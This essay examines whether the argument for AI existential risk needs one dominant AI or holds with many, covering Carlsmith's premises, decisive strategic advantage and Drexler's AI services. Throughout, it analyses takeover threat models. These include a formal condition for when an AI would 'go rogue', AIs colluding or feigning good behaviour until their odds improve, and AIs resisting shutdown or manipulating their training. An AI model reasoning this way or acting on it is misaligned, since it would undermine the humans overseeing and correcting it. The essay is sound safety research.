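# Does the AI risk argument need one dominant AI, or does it hold with many?

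## The risk argument and the place of a single dominant AI

The best-known argument that advanced artificial intelligence could end human control of the world is the argument from power-seeking. Its simplest version begins with developers building AI systems that are highly capable and pursue goals, in the sense that they make plans and carry them out. Some of these systems have goals that nobody intended. Power helps with most goals, because an AI can achieve more with more money, computers and influence, and will probably fail at its goal if somebody switches it off. So some of the systems seek power, and because they are better than humans at gaining it, humans permanently lose control.

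That outline does not specify how many AIs there are. The most familiar version of the argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, involves a single AI so far ahead of everybody else that it could take over the world alone. Assuming a single dominant AI makes several steps of the argument easier, and those steps need to be re-examined for a world in which different developers build many AIs of roughly equal strength.

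### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. They concern AI systems with three properties. Such systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and execute plans using a model of the world. And the model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people and things. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The premises, with the credence he gave each, are:

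1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
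5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation (95%).

Each percentage assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the credence in the whole argument is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

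Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for all the premises gives about 5%, while multiplying only the first four gives about 13.5%. He therefore thought power-seeking AIs were a good deal more likely to do enormous damage than to end human control, and nearly all of the gap comes from premise 5.

These figures are out of date, and they were never firm. Carlsmith's low and high settings for the premises gave totals from 0.1% to 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%. In November 2025, in the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future. That claim is broader and has no 2070 deadline, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures. The first premise is the most out of date. Carlsmith (2025),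 in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, judged that AI agents already met several of the conditions for dangerous agency, at least weakly, including the ability to plan and behaviour that follows from the plans.

### Misalignment, power-seeking and disempowerment

A *misaligned* AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment differs from malfunction. Carlsmith contrasts a nuclear plant melting down, which is a malfunction, with a heat-seeking missile that works perfectly well but homes in on the wrong target. He applies the word "misaligned" to behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives, while other writers apply it to the objectives themselves. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) compares several such definitions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and finds that they all centre on goals or behaviour that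 humans did not intend or would not want.

On any of these definitions, a small flaw in an AI's values is enough to make it misaligned. Thorstad's example is an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which nobody needs to fear. The argument needs a much worse kind of misalignment, in which the AI cares so much about some goal, or so little about humans, that it would accept their permanent loss of control to get what it wants. Thorstad doubts that developers will produce such systems, partly because language models understand human instructions and morals well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because an AI that understood what its testers wanted to hear would give the same answer whatever its goals were. Carlsmith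 had already made that point about tests in 2021.

*Power-seeking* means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence in ways that humans did not authorise. Much misaligned behaviour is not power-seeking. Carlsmith describes an AI that manages an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends current to only one of the two towns it should supply. People in the other town may be seriously harmed, but the AI is not trying to stop anyone from fixing the fault. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted its operators' attempts to disconnect it from the grid.

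*Disempowerment* is the loss, by humans as a whole, of the ability to decide what happens to them. This excludes a coup that leaves one group of humans in charge of the rest, which is a different kind of disaster. Carlsmith also restricts premise 6 to disempowerment that humans did not choose. He leaves open that people might one day knowingly decide to share power with AI systems, and might be right to do so.

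### Dominant powers and numbers of AIs

Bostrom calls the single AI's lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. An AI has one when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (*Superintelligence*, quoted in Carlsmith's 2025 essay). Whether they are sufficient depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler has to be safe from attack afterwards. An AI could therefore be able to do terrible harm without having a decisive strategic advantage.

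An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to set up a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be a singleton. Bostrom even counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, provided it coordinates behaviour across the whole world. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore one of several ways to reach a singleton, and an AI with the advantage might never use it.

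A *unipolar* world has one dominant power, and a *multipolar* world has several, none of which can override the others. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines multipolar slightly differently, as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The difference matters because a world with several matched powers today could still end up with one.

None of these words refers to the number of AIs. A world may contain millions of AIs and still be unipolar. Bostrom says a singleton "need not be monolithic". It can contain any number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so long as one agency has the final say. There may also be many AIs before one becomes dominant. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligent AI to arrive in a world already full of somewhat weaker ones, and whether it dominates them depends on how far ahead it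 is and on what they have been doing to contain it.

Even if every firm, ministry and army in the world used copies of one model, there might be no dominant power. The copies would work for rival owners, and they might not want the same things even if all of them were misaligned. Carlsmith observes that each copy might want long-term power for itself in particular, and compares them to clones of a psychopathic egoist, who would have identical characters but still be rivals. If the copies did share a goal and acted on it together, then under Bostrom's definition they would be one agency, however many machines they ran on.

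### Whether power-seeking pays

The number of powers starts to matter at premise 4, because a misaligned AI that plans well will seek power only if it judges that doing so is worthwhile. The usual reason to think it will is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means, including power, are useful for so many ends that agents with very different goals will pursue them.

Thorstad objects that the usefulness of power does not show that AIs would pursue it far enough to end human control permanently, which the argument needs to reach disempowerment. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The objection is fair, but it has little to do with how many AIs there are, because his other values stop him even when success is assumed. The number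 of rivals affects how likely an AI is to succeed and how much it would gain.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a formal result on that half. The paper defines power as the range of prospects an agent can bring about, and works out what an agent with unknown goals would choose. More power is often the better bet, but options can't always be ranked by power, and one of Tarsney's proofs uses a case where they can't. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The agent can rule out any one outcome and face an equal chance of the other nine. Or it can favour any one outcome, which then has a 3 in 12 chance while each of the others has 1 in 12. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should rule that one out, because it is then certain of a good result, compared with 11 chances in 12 otherwise. An agent that wants only one outcome should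 favour it, for a chance of 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Without some knowledge of the agent's goals, we can't say which option it will take, so there is no general answer to which one gives it more power.

Instrumental convergence is most informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining total control, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do no better, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. In a complex multipolar world, where even the strongest agent cannot hope for such power and trying to get it is dangerous, Tarsney thinks we may learn "relatively little" from instrumental convergence about how AIs will behave.

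This limits what we can predict, but it is no reason to expect restraint. Tarsney's agents also have random goals and maximise expected utility (they choose whatever has the best average result by their own scoring), and he does not claim that trained AIs will be like that. Competition can even give an AI a motive to take a resource just to keep it from a rival, as an experiment described in Carlsmith's report shows. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to lock up the ramps before the seekers could reach them, although they had no direct use for ramps themselves. Nobody had forbidden this, so it was not power-seeking in the sense defined above.

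Carlsmith has since conceded part of the problem. In his 2025 essay, he writes that the classic literature concentrates on an AI that could take over very easily, in which case its incentives would almost always favor doing so. He also writes that his own 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of passing over the harder cases.

### Whether it scales to all of humanity

Assuming a single dominant AI helps premise 5 more than any other premise. If one misaligned AI can overpower everyone, its success would itself disempower humanity. But Carlsmith wrote the premise without that assumption. The phrase "in aggregate" allows for many systems, each taking a part. He also denied that the argument needs a *concentrated take-off*, a jump in AI capability that leaves one actor with far more powerful systems than anyone else.

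Carlsmith argues by analogy. No single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to it. Humans compete and cooperate in complicated ways, but the outcome for chimpanzees is much the same as if one human were in charge. For the question of human control, he writes, "what matters is whether humans have been left out".

I think the analogy establishes that disempowerment without a single ruler is possible.

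The chimpanzee analogy does not establish that humans are as likely to lose power to many AIs as to a single dominant one. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, as Carlsmith notes, whereas humans train and test AI systems and can use some of them to monitor others. A misaligned AI in a multipolar world has to get past the training, testing and monitoring, as well as other misaligned AIs with plans of their own.

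For many AIs to put humans in what Carlsmith calls a "tenuous" position, basically all of the most capable systems would have to be seeking power in misaligned ways, and those systems would have to drive most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. Premise 4 refers only to "some" deployed systems, which is enough if there is one dominant AI and it is among them. Without a dominant AI, the argument needs something close to "all", which premises 3 and 4 do not establish as they stand. The 40% that Carlsmith gave premise 5 covers both kinds of world, so it does not show how much this requirement weakens the argument.

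In an intermediate outcome, humans might be unable to remove a group of misaligned AIs, or unwilling to make the sacrifices needed, and share power with them instead. This would not amount to disempowerment, but Carlsmith doubted that the arrangement would last, since AIs with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase their share.

A balance among AIs does not by itself make humans safe. Carlsmith argued in 2025 that if people rely on some powerful AIs to hold others in check, they are vulnerable to the AIs joining forces and to each AI separately ceasing to take instructions. If no AI can win alone, an argument based on either possibility has to explain why so many systems are misaligned at once, which the single-AI argument did not. It also has to explain why the systems cooperate, or why they break away so close together that humans cannot deal with them one at a time. A third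 possibility replaces the misalignment premise with competition among obedient AIs, which push humans out while acting on behalf of their owners.

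## How a decisive advantage shortens the argument

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith tries to fill the gap he had found in his own report. He compares all the options an AI has, instead of asking only whether power would be useful to it.

Carlsmith starts with an AI that makes plans, carries them out and cares about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. (An AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to break into more computers, even though they would help.) He then reduces its decision to a choice between its best plan for "going rogue", his phrase for unauthorised power-seeking, and its best plan that doesn't involve going rogue.

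### The condition for going rogue

Four quantities describe the choice:

- S is the value of success to the AI, after counting whatever it dislikes about getting there.
- F is the value of trying and failing.
- N is the value of the best non-rogue plan.
- p is the AI's own estimate of the chance that the rogue plan succeeds.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but if she succeeded she would have to leave the country and live under a new identity. N depends on how much she likes her job and salary. F covers harmless failures, such as never getting into the system, as well as arrest. She may also not want to lie and steal, which Carlsmith calls an *inhibition* about the path.

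He gives no formula, and he doesn't assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value. For an AI that does, the formula is short. Going rogue is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average, so the AI prefers it when

pS + (1 − p)F > N

Moving F to the other side gives p(S − F) > N − F, and as long as success is better than failure, we can divide:

p > (N − F)/(S − F)

The fraction on the right shows where N falls between failure and success. If S = 1, F = 0 and N = 0.3, the AI already has 30% of what success would bring over failure, so it needs a better than 30% chance of success to justify risking that. The employee has even odds, so she should steal only if her present life is worse than the midpoint between getting away with it and failing.

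People can change each of these terms. If failure becomes much worse for the AI in the example (F = −1), it needs a 65% chance of success. If its life under human control improves to N = 0.6, it needs 60%. If its inhibitions against the necessary lying and hacking take 0.2 off the value of success, it needs 37.5%, or 50% if a failed attempt would involve the same lying and hacking. Carlsmith compares this mixture of measures to the way societies prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He is wary of making failure worse for AIs, on both ethical and practical grounds.

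### What nearly certain success removes

Equivalently, the AI goes rogue if its gain from success, S − N, is more than (1 − p)/p times its loss from failure, N − F. If p is 50%, the gain has to be bigger than the loss, but if p is 99%, it only has to be more than 1/99 of the loss. A decisive strategic advantage puts p close to 1, so the AI can all but ignore failure and the condition reduces to S > N.

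Inhibitions also lose most of their effect if the AI has many ways to take over. Carlsmith considers an AI that can take over very easily and by a very wide variety of methods, which is a little stronger than Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage. If developers train such an AI never to lie, it might find a way to mislead people that doesn't fit its own concept of lying. Carlsmith's 2024 post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* mentions that an AI might be unwilling to kill but willing to design another AI that would. Developers can't make the AI averse to everything risky, because it would then be useless. Ease doesn't guarantee variety, since an AI's only path to power might be almost sure to work but repugnant to it. Carlsmith still expects the two to go together, because a takeover that can survive many obstacles probably has many routes.

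S > N is a very weak requirement. Bostrom imagined an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can check repeatedly that the paperclip exists. It gains almost nothing by this, but that is reason enough because it loses nothing by taking over. An AI that already got 99% of what it wanted from a world under human control would have the same reason to take over, to get the last 1%. So someone making the classic argument can go quickly from "power is useful" to "the AI will take it" without looking closely at the AI's motives.

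Even here, S > N can be false. Carlsmith points out that you might like to be given a flourishing kingdom but not want to take it if you had to bomb it to rubble. An AI may also care about several things, some of which conquest would get in the way of. Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In that case p is 1, but his regard for other people brings S below N. His objection is harder to get around than a rule against lying, because every method of robbing the bank takes other people's money. Similarly, an AI that was averse to ruling over humans at all would gain nothing from having a hundred ways to do it. Carlsmith accepts that developers might instil such an aversion, so the short argument still includes one claim about motives, that developers will fail to instil it.

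### When failure is a real possibility

In the paperclip story, the AI no longer has a reason to attempt takeover once the attempt carries a small risk. Carlsmith supposes a 1% chance that the attempt fails, the AI is shut down and its paperclip is destroyed. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, it would need a better than 99.9% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, and it has only 99%.

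Formal work sometimes takes the same shortcut. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, and calculates that a far-sighted AI with a 1% risk of shutdown at each step has a strong incentive to attempt a takeover. In that model, obedience is worth about 50 units of reward and a costless takeover is worth 99. If attempts could fail and failure was worth nothing, the same AI would need roughly a 51% chance of success before an attempt was better than obedience.

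When the AI is less likely to succeed, it isn't enough to show that it would gain something from power. With a 10% chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure, so the argument needs evidence about the size of both. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) takes the case from instrumental convergence seriously but grants that we shouldn't expect an AI to try to disempower humanity if the expected losses from doing so outweigh the benefits.

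Much of the disagreement is about N, the AI's prospects if it behaves. One reader who replied to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* put N close to zero, arguing that the AI's values would have almost no overlap with ours. Another thought N could be high even for an AI with alien values, because it could sell its labour, grow rich lawfully and buy an enormous number of paperclips. War would be wasteful by comparison, and other AIs would have their own reasons to resist a conqueror. The second reply depends on humans letting AIs own property and keep it. An AI that expects its developer to delete it next month, and doesn't want to be deleted, has little to lose. If N = 0.05 and F = 0, any chance of success above 5% is worth taking.

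The value of success is no easier to pin down. An AI that needs allies will probably have to share the gains with them, and a damaged world may be worth less to it than an intact one. It also matters how quickly the AI's appetite runs out. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, build on a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill to make AIs so risk-averse about resources that humans could afford to pay them not to rebel. They use a utility curve on which x dollars are worth

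u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

The AI's utility is −1 with no money and would rise only to 0 with unlimited wealth. A guaranteed $300 raises it to about −0.05, which is 95% of the way. If a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, it should turn down the $300 only when rebellion has more than a 95% chance of success. A *risk-neutral* AI, which values each extra dollar equally, would turn down the $300 for a chance of just over three in ten billion at a trillion dollars.

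Developers can partly train this attitude in. Dhoot and colleagues wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open-weight Qwen and Gemma models to behave as if they had been given that description. These models then chose the suitably cautious option about as well as models trained on the test's own format, though one Gemma model was too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted. The choices were hypothetical, and nobody knows whether a much more capable AI with a real chance of escape would still act like the character.

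Models without such training seem to be moving toward risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 as worth about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newest models. It was more cautious, and its attitude varied with the subject. However, all the gambles had even odds, while a takeover attempt might offer a small chance of an enormous gain. The researchers also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what agents do.

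A low p today also doesn't mean that an AI is loyal. Its best non-rogue plan may be to behave well until its odds improve, and N then includes the value of a later attempt. The reader who put N near zero made a related objection, that AIs in this position would choose plans that look harmless but improve their chances. An AI that does this by gaining unauthorised access is already seeking power, but on a smaller scale, where its chance of success may be much higher. The framework also applies to these smaller steps, but each has its own S, F and p, so an AI can have a motive to take one without having a motive to take over the world.

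Tarsney leaves open the general question of how likely an AI with unknown goals is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off. He thinks this would be the most interesting thing to calculate, but calculating it would require well-founded assumptions about the AI's goals and the risks it would face, and he doesn't claim to have them.

### Whether the first superintelligent AI would have the advantage

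Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that if AI capabilities escalated extremely fast, the first superintelligent AI (one vastly better than humans across the board) would have a decisive strategic advantage. But he doesn't think this is obvious.

The first superintelligent AI may not have a decisive advantage, partly because slightly weaker AIs will already exist when it arrives. Its developer will probably have used some of them, perhaps in large numbers, to strengthen computer security and look for holes in the monitoring, and some may be watching the new AI as it works. Rival developers will have AIs too, and these may be close behind. It isn't clear how much of an advantage superintelligence gives over many fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans. Carlsmith adds that the leading AI might have to train new AIs to stay ahead, and these might not share its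 aims. It would then depend on cooperation from others, which a decisive advantage was supposed to make unnecessary.

His doubts apply to a world that has prepared. He guesses that if such an AI appeared today, it could easily overcome our best efforts to contain it and would then have several plausible ways to take over.

The preparations create a risk of their own, because they mostly consist of other powerful AIs. In his 2024 post *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith imagines an Agent A that humans can hold in check only with the help of Agents B, C and D. A no longer has a decisive advantage, but the four together might, so humans now depend on the motives of several AIs instead of one.

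This doesn't follow in every case. Humans may be able to monitor all of the agents' communication. Systems that don't pursue goals of their own could do some of the checking, and so could AIs that care only about the task in front of them, since looking for a back door in code needs no long-term aims. Conventional tools that humans can verify would also help. Carlsmith still thinks this kind of dependence will be much harder to avoid than a single AI with a decisive advantage, because he expects restraining a superintelligent AI to take a great deal of work by AIs that are nearly as capable.

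### Global vulnerability and easy power-seeking

Carlsmith uses the term *global vulnerability conditions* for the wider class of situations in which humans keep control only because they successfully restrict what their AIs can do, because the AIs choose not to seek power, or through a mixture of the two. A single AI with a decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case. In a less serious *local* vulnerability, an AI might, for instance, be able to manipulate its own training and protect its current values without any real prospect of escaping or taking over.

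Whether a world is globally vulnerable depends on what its AIs could do if nobody actively restricted them. A world can therefore be globally vulnerable even when working security contains every powerful AI, because its safety depends on that security. But AIs in a vulnerable world won't necessarily rebel. Carlsmith thinks ordinary training could easily produce AIs with no interest in a 1% chance of ruling the world if it would require a lot of lying, stealing and murder.

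He also separates *easy* power-seeking, where an attempt would very probably succeed, from *non-easy* power-seeking, where an attempt has a real but not high chance. For example, you might get away with robbing your local drugstore, but the difficulty is one of the reasons you don't try. If power-seeking is easy, the AI only has to find S greater than N; otherwise, the whole inequality applies. Humans also have some room to learn in the non-easy case, because an attempt may well fail and leave them in charge, with evidence of what their AIs are willing to do.

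The classic argument can be short because it assumes that one AI could take over easily. Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning can apply to many AIs, whether they join forces or break away separately, as long as taking over would be easy for them. But if they have to join forces, an AI that can't win alone would think its chance of success was high only if it expected enough of the others to take part.

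## Drexler's case for AI services instead of one agent

The condition for going rogue applies to an AI that plans far ahead and has a use for power. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that the most capable AI has to be like that. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI could become better than humans at every task without anyone building an all-purpose agent. Instead, a large collection of systems would together cover every task, with each system doing a limited job for a person or another program. He called these jobs services and the whole arrangement *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS.

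Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was a colleague. He agrees with Bostrom that a self-improving superintelligent agent could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether anyone needs such an agent and what the world will be like when somebody builds one. In Bostrom's best-known scenario, the agent confronts humans who have no comparable AI to help them, while Drexler expects it to arrive later, when humans already have superintelligent help.

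### How research could lead to general ability

Drexler's argument has four premises:

1. New AI comes from research and development, which consists of many separate tasks.
2. AI can take over these tasks one by one, so AI progress can speed itself up without a self-improving agent.
3. The services that result can each perform a bounded task with bounded resources.
4. Together, the services can do anything that an all-purpose agent could do.

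Drexler argues that AI can speed up AI development without any system rewriting itself. In the usual story of an *intelligence explosion*, one AI improves its own design, becomes more intelligent and so gets better at improving its design. Drexler starts instead from how people develop AI. Some researchers invent training algorithms, while others write benchmarks, look for better network designs or work on chips, and nobody has to be good at all of this. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do each of these jobs. By 2019 researchers were already using machine learning to find network designs and tune training settings, although humans still had to decide what the search should cover. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation of tools helps to build the next.

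Drexler also argues that an AI able to redesign itself could design other AIs, and that its developers would presumably use that skill in their ordinary research before it redesigned itself. Automated research could then produce agents, but it could also continue without them.

The case for bounded tasks depends on separating learning from competence. People learn on the job, but a developer can train an AI and then release a version that never changes. Drexler compares such a system to an expert who has lost the ability to form long-term memories but can still solve problems brilliantly.

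A system can also use great intelligence without having large goals. Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might have to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use this knowledge only to turn one text into another, and gaining power wouldn't help it do that. Instrumental convergence applies to goals that reach indefinitely far into the future. Bostrom himself holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*), and Drexler points out that this includes small, short-lived goals. Drexler also expected efficiency to help, because abilities that a task doesn't require cost money to build and run, so a system optimised for its job would have no spare capacity for planning to take over the world.

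No fixed list of services could cover every task people will think of, so Drexler's collection includes services that develop new services. When a client wants something that no existing system can do, these development services find out what the client needs, build a system, test it and improve it after release. With them included, he thinks "comprehensive" in CAIS means the same as "general" in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

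### A bridge and a cure for cancer

Drexler works through the case of engineering design because it looks dangerous. A system that designs things for people has to model the world, make plans and talk to humans. For a new bridge, his scheme would go roughly like this:

1. A conversational service asks the city what it wants.
2. Another service turns the answers into a technical specification, with loads, materials and a budget, and goes back to the city if the requirements conflict.
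3. Design services propose bridges, and other services simulate them and score them against the specification. This repeats until some designs are good enough. Useful ones go into a library for later projects.
4. Critics look for faults and compare rival designs, and the city chooses one.
5. Developers use the experience of building and running the bridge to improve the services.

Every stage involves planning, but each system's task ends when it delivers a specification, a drawing or a score. None of them has the job of getting the bridge built or of making itself more capable. The project might still include agents. A self-driving lorry that delivers the steel is an agent, but its task ends at the building site, so it is also a service in Drexler's sense. The city would create the kind of agent that worries Bostrom if it gave one system the goal of a finished bridge and let it choose the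 means, including how to raise money, deal with objectors and keep itself running until the work was done.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system assigned to cure cancer steals resources, covers the planet with robotic laboratories and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler replies that developers would have no reason to treat cancer research as a single task. Modelling cells, running experiments, allocating funds and treating patients take different skills, and the law already requires human oversight of the most dangerous parts.

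Peter McCluskey, quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), guessed that human checks on AI services might delay a cancer cure by hours or by months, compared with an agent working alone. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

### Whether general ability requires one agent

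Drexler's report makes three claims that need separate arguments: that general ability doesn't require a single agent, that a single agent isn't the most likely way to achieve it, and that a world of AI services would be safer.

Drexler's argument is strongest when he says that general ability doesn't require a single agent. Companies already do things that no employee could do alone, because people with different training divide up the work. Some writers on AI safety had assumed that a group of superintelligent systems would behave as one agent, perhaps because of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising expected utility. But the theorem is about individual agents, and it doesn't imply that a group of them will act as one. In the bridge project, a designer does well when the city accepts its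 design and a critic does well when it finds a fault, so they need not be trying to raise the same score. The city can also talk to the critic without the designer, which would be impossible if they were one agent.

But dividing a system into parts doesn't prevent it from being an agent. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, points out that we could call each lobe of the human brain a service without making the brain any less dangerous. Drexler's safety case needs every part to have a known job, and some work may be hard to divide into such parts. For example, while writing his critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it constantly. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding while another did the writing.

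Something also has to decide which services to use and how to combine them. Ngo thinks this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to supervise plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case he and Drexler would disagree about whether the divided version could compete.

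An even simpler combination may be enough. Suppose one service spends an hour writing a plan, and another carries out the next step, records the result and stops. Each has a bounded task, but the plan may run for years. If someone asks for the fastest possible cure for cancer, the plan might include deceiving regulators and acquiring laboratories, even though the planner has no goal beyond writing it. This arrangement still has one advantage over an opaque agent, because a person can read the plan before the other service acts on it, although an owner in a hurry can skip that step.

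Drexler admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services might combine into something that behaves like an agent without anyone intending it. So although general ability can exist without a general agent, calling the parts services doesn't show that the system they form isn't one.

### Whether developers would build agents anyway

Drexler thinks services are the most likely route mainly because of incentives. Customers want a spacecraft, a proof or a cure, and if services can provide it, an all-purpose agent adds nothing they would pay for. He also argues that such an agent would be harder to build, because its developers would have to fit every ability into one system. In his *Book Review* (2019) of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to physical technology. Engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines,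 whereas evolution had to make one body that could run, lift and fight.

Critics doubted that the comparison would hold for intelligence. Hanson quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who agreed that services would probably come first but expected one large agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could make it. Shah pointed to *end-to-end training*, which had already beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language. It adjusts a whole system to get the final result right, instead of having engineers decide what each part should do. Ngo adds that many services would need the same abilities, so it would be more efficient to put them in one system, especially one that could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

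Alexander wasn't sure that developers could keep agency out of AI services. A system that plans a defence against nuclear attack would have few past cases to learn from and would seem to need general common sense. If the best way to train it is to let it practise in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo practised against itself, it might develop drives as animals did. Very capable thinking may also depend on choosing what to look at, which books to read and whom to ask, and it isn't clear that a system can do this well without pursuing goals. Drexler agrees that some services will need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as they go, but he doesn't think that makes them agents with large goals.

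People have long wanted to build AGI agents, and Drexler still thought it likely that AGI "will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". Comprehensive AI services would make this easier, because they could include building an agent. Some people might also want an agent because it might let them take over before anyone was ready to stop it, and low demand from ordinary customers would do little to discourage them.

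### Uneven innovation and uneven tasks

Hanson had argued for years against the idea that one small project would suddenly leap ahead of the world, because innovation is rarely so "lumpy" and most progress comes in many small steps by many people. He noticed that Drexler's argument is about the lumpiness of tasks instead. A task is lumpy if it covers a wide range of work and dividing it up would make it much less efficient, so one big system has to do it all.

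For one agent to outgrow everyone else, innovation must come in a big leap and the task must be large and hard to divide. If innovation is gradual but tasks are hard to divide, several developers may build all-purpose agents at about the same time, and none of the agents will be dominant. If innovation comes in big leaps but tasks divide easily, one developer may get far ahead with a collection of bounded services. The world might then have a dominant company or government, but no dominant AI.

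Hanson looks at firms to judge how lumpy AI tasks will be. Economists who study "make or buy" choices find that a firm tends to do work itself if it needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and otherwise does better to buy from others. This makes some firms large, but most scholars don't think that unregulated firms would become huge, though Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies and many people still find this plausible. Hanson expects AI systems to follow similar patterns, and notes that even the best machine learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure. If people are worried about very large AI firms, he would start by removing things that favour size, such as patent pools and the fixed costs of complying with regulation.

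The comparison gives some support to Ngo as well as to Drexler. Ngo's essay would be hard to contract out, because he couldn't have written down in advance what the writer needed to know. It is an empirical question how many valuable tasks are like this, and we can't answer it from the history of firms, because firms are made up of people. A company that wants another thousand experts has to find and train them, whereas the owner of an AI can copy it.

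### One model for many tasks

Drexler did not anticipate the *foundation model*, which a developer trains on a very wide range of data and then adapts to many uses. In 2019 he wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default". He cited the separate networks for recognising faces, playing Go and translating languages as evidence that AI would stay divided, and he thought an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after his report. A single model can now translate, write software, summarise documents and answer medical questions.

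The economics are easy to see with some invented numbers. If it costs $100 million to train a separate system for each of 1,000 tasks, the total is $100 billion. If a general model costs $10 billion and adapting it to a task costs $1 million, the total is $11 billion. Almost all of that is spending on the general model, and afterwards each new task costs only 1% of what it did before. Automation might therefore spread to many tasks quickly, instead of reaching them one at a time. Only a few firms can afford to train the best general models, and services that look unrelated may share a base model and its flaws. (Whether they should then count as one AI is a separate question.)

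A small model that only translates is cheaper to run than a large one that can also advise a chief executive, so developers still have a reason to cut a general model down once they know what they want it for. But cost is a much weaker barrier to building general systems than Drexler supposed, because developers now start with a general model.

Four years later, Drexler acknowledged that language models were unlike anything he had anticipated, but he still thought his abstract picture fitted the world well. He argued that general ability makes specialised services easier to create, since a prompt or some further training is enough to turn a general model into a translator or a programming assistant. He conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that an all-purpose agent would be harder to build, because they showed that one system could have a wide range of abilities.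 He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected.

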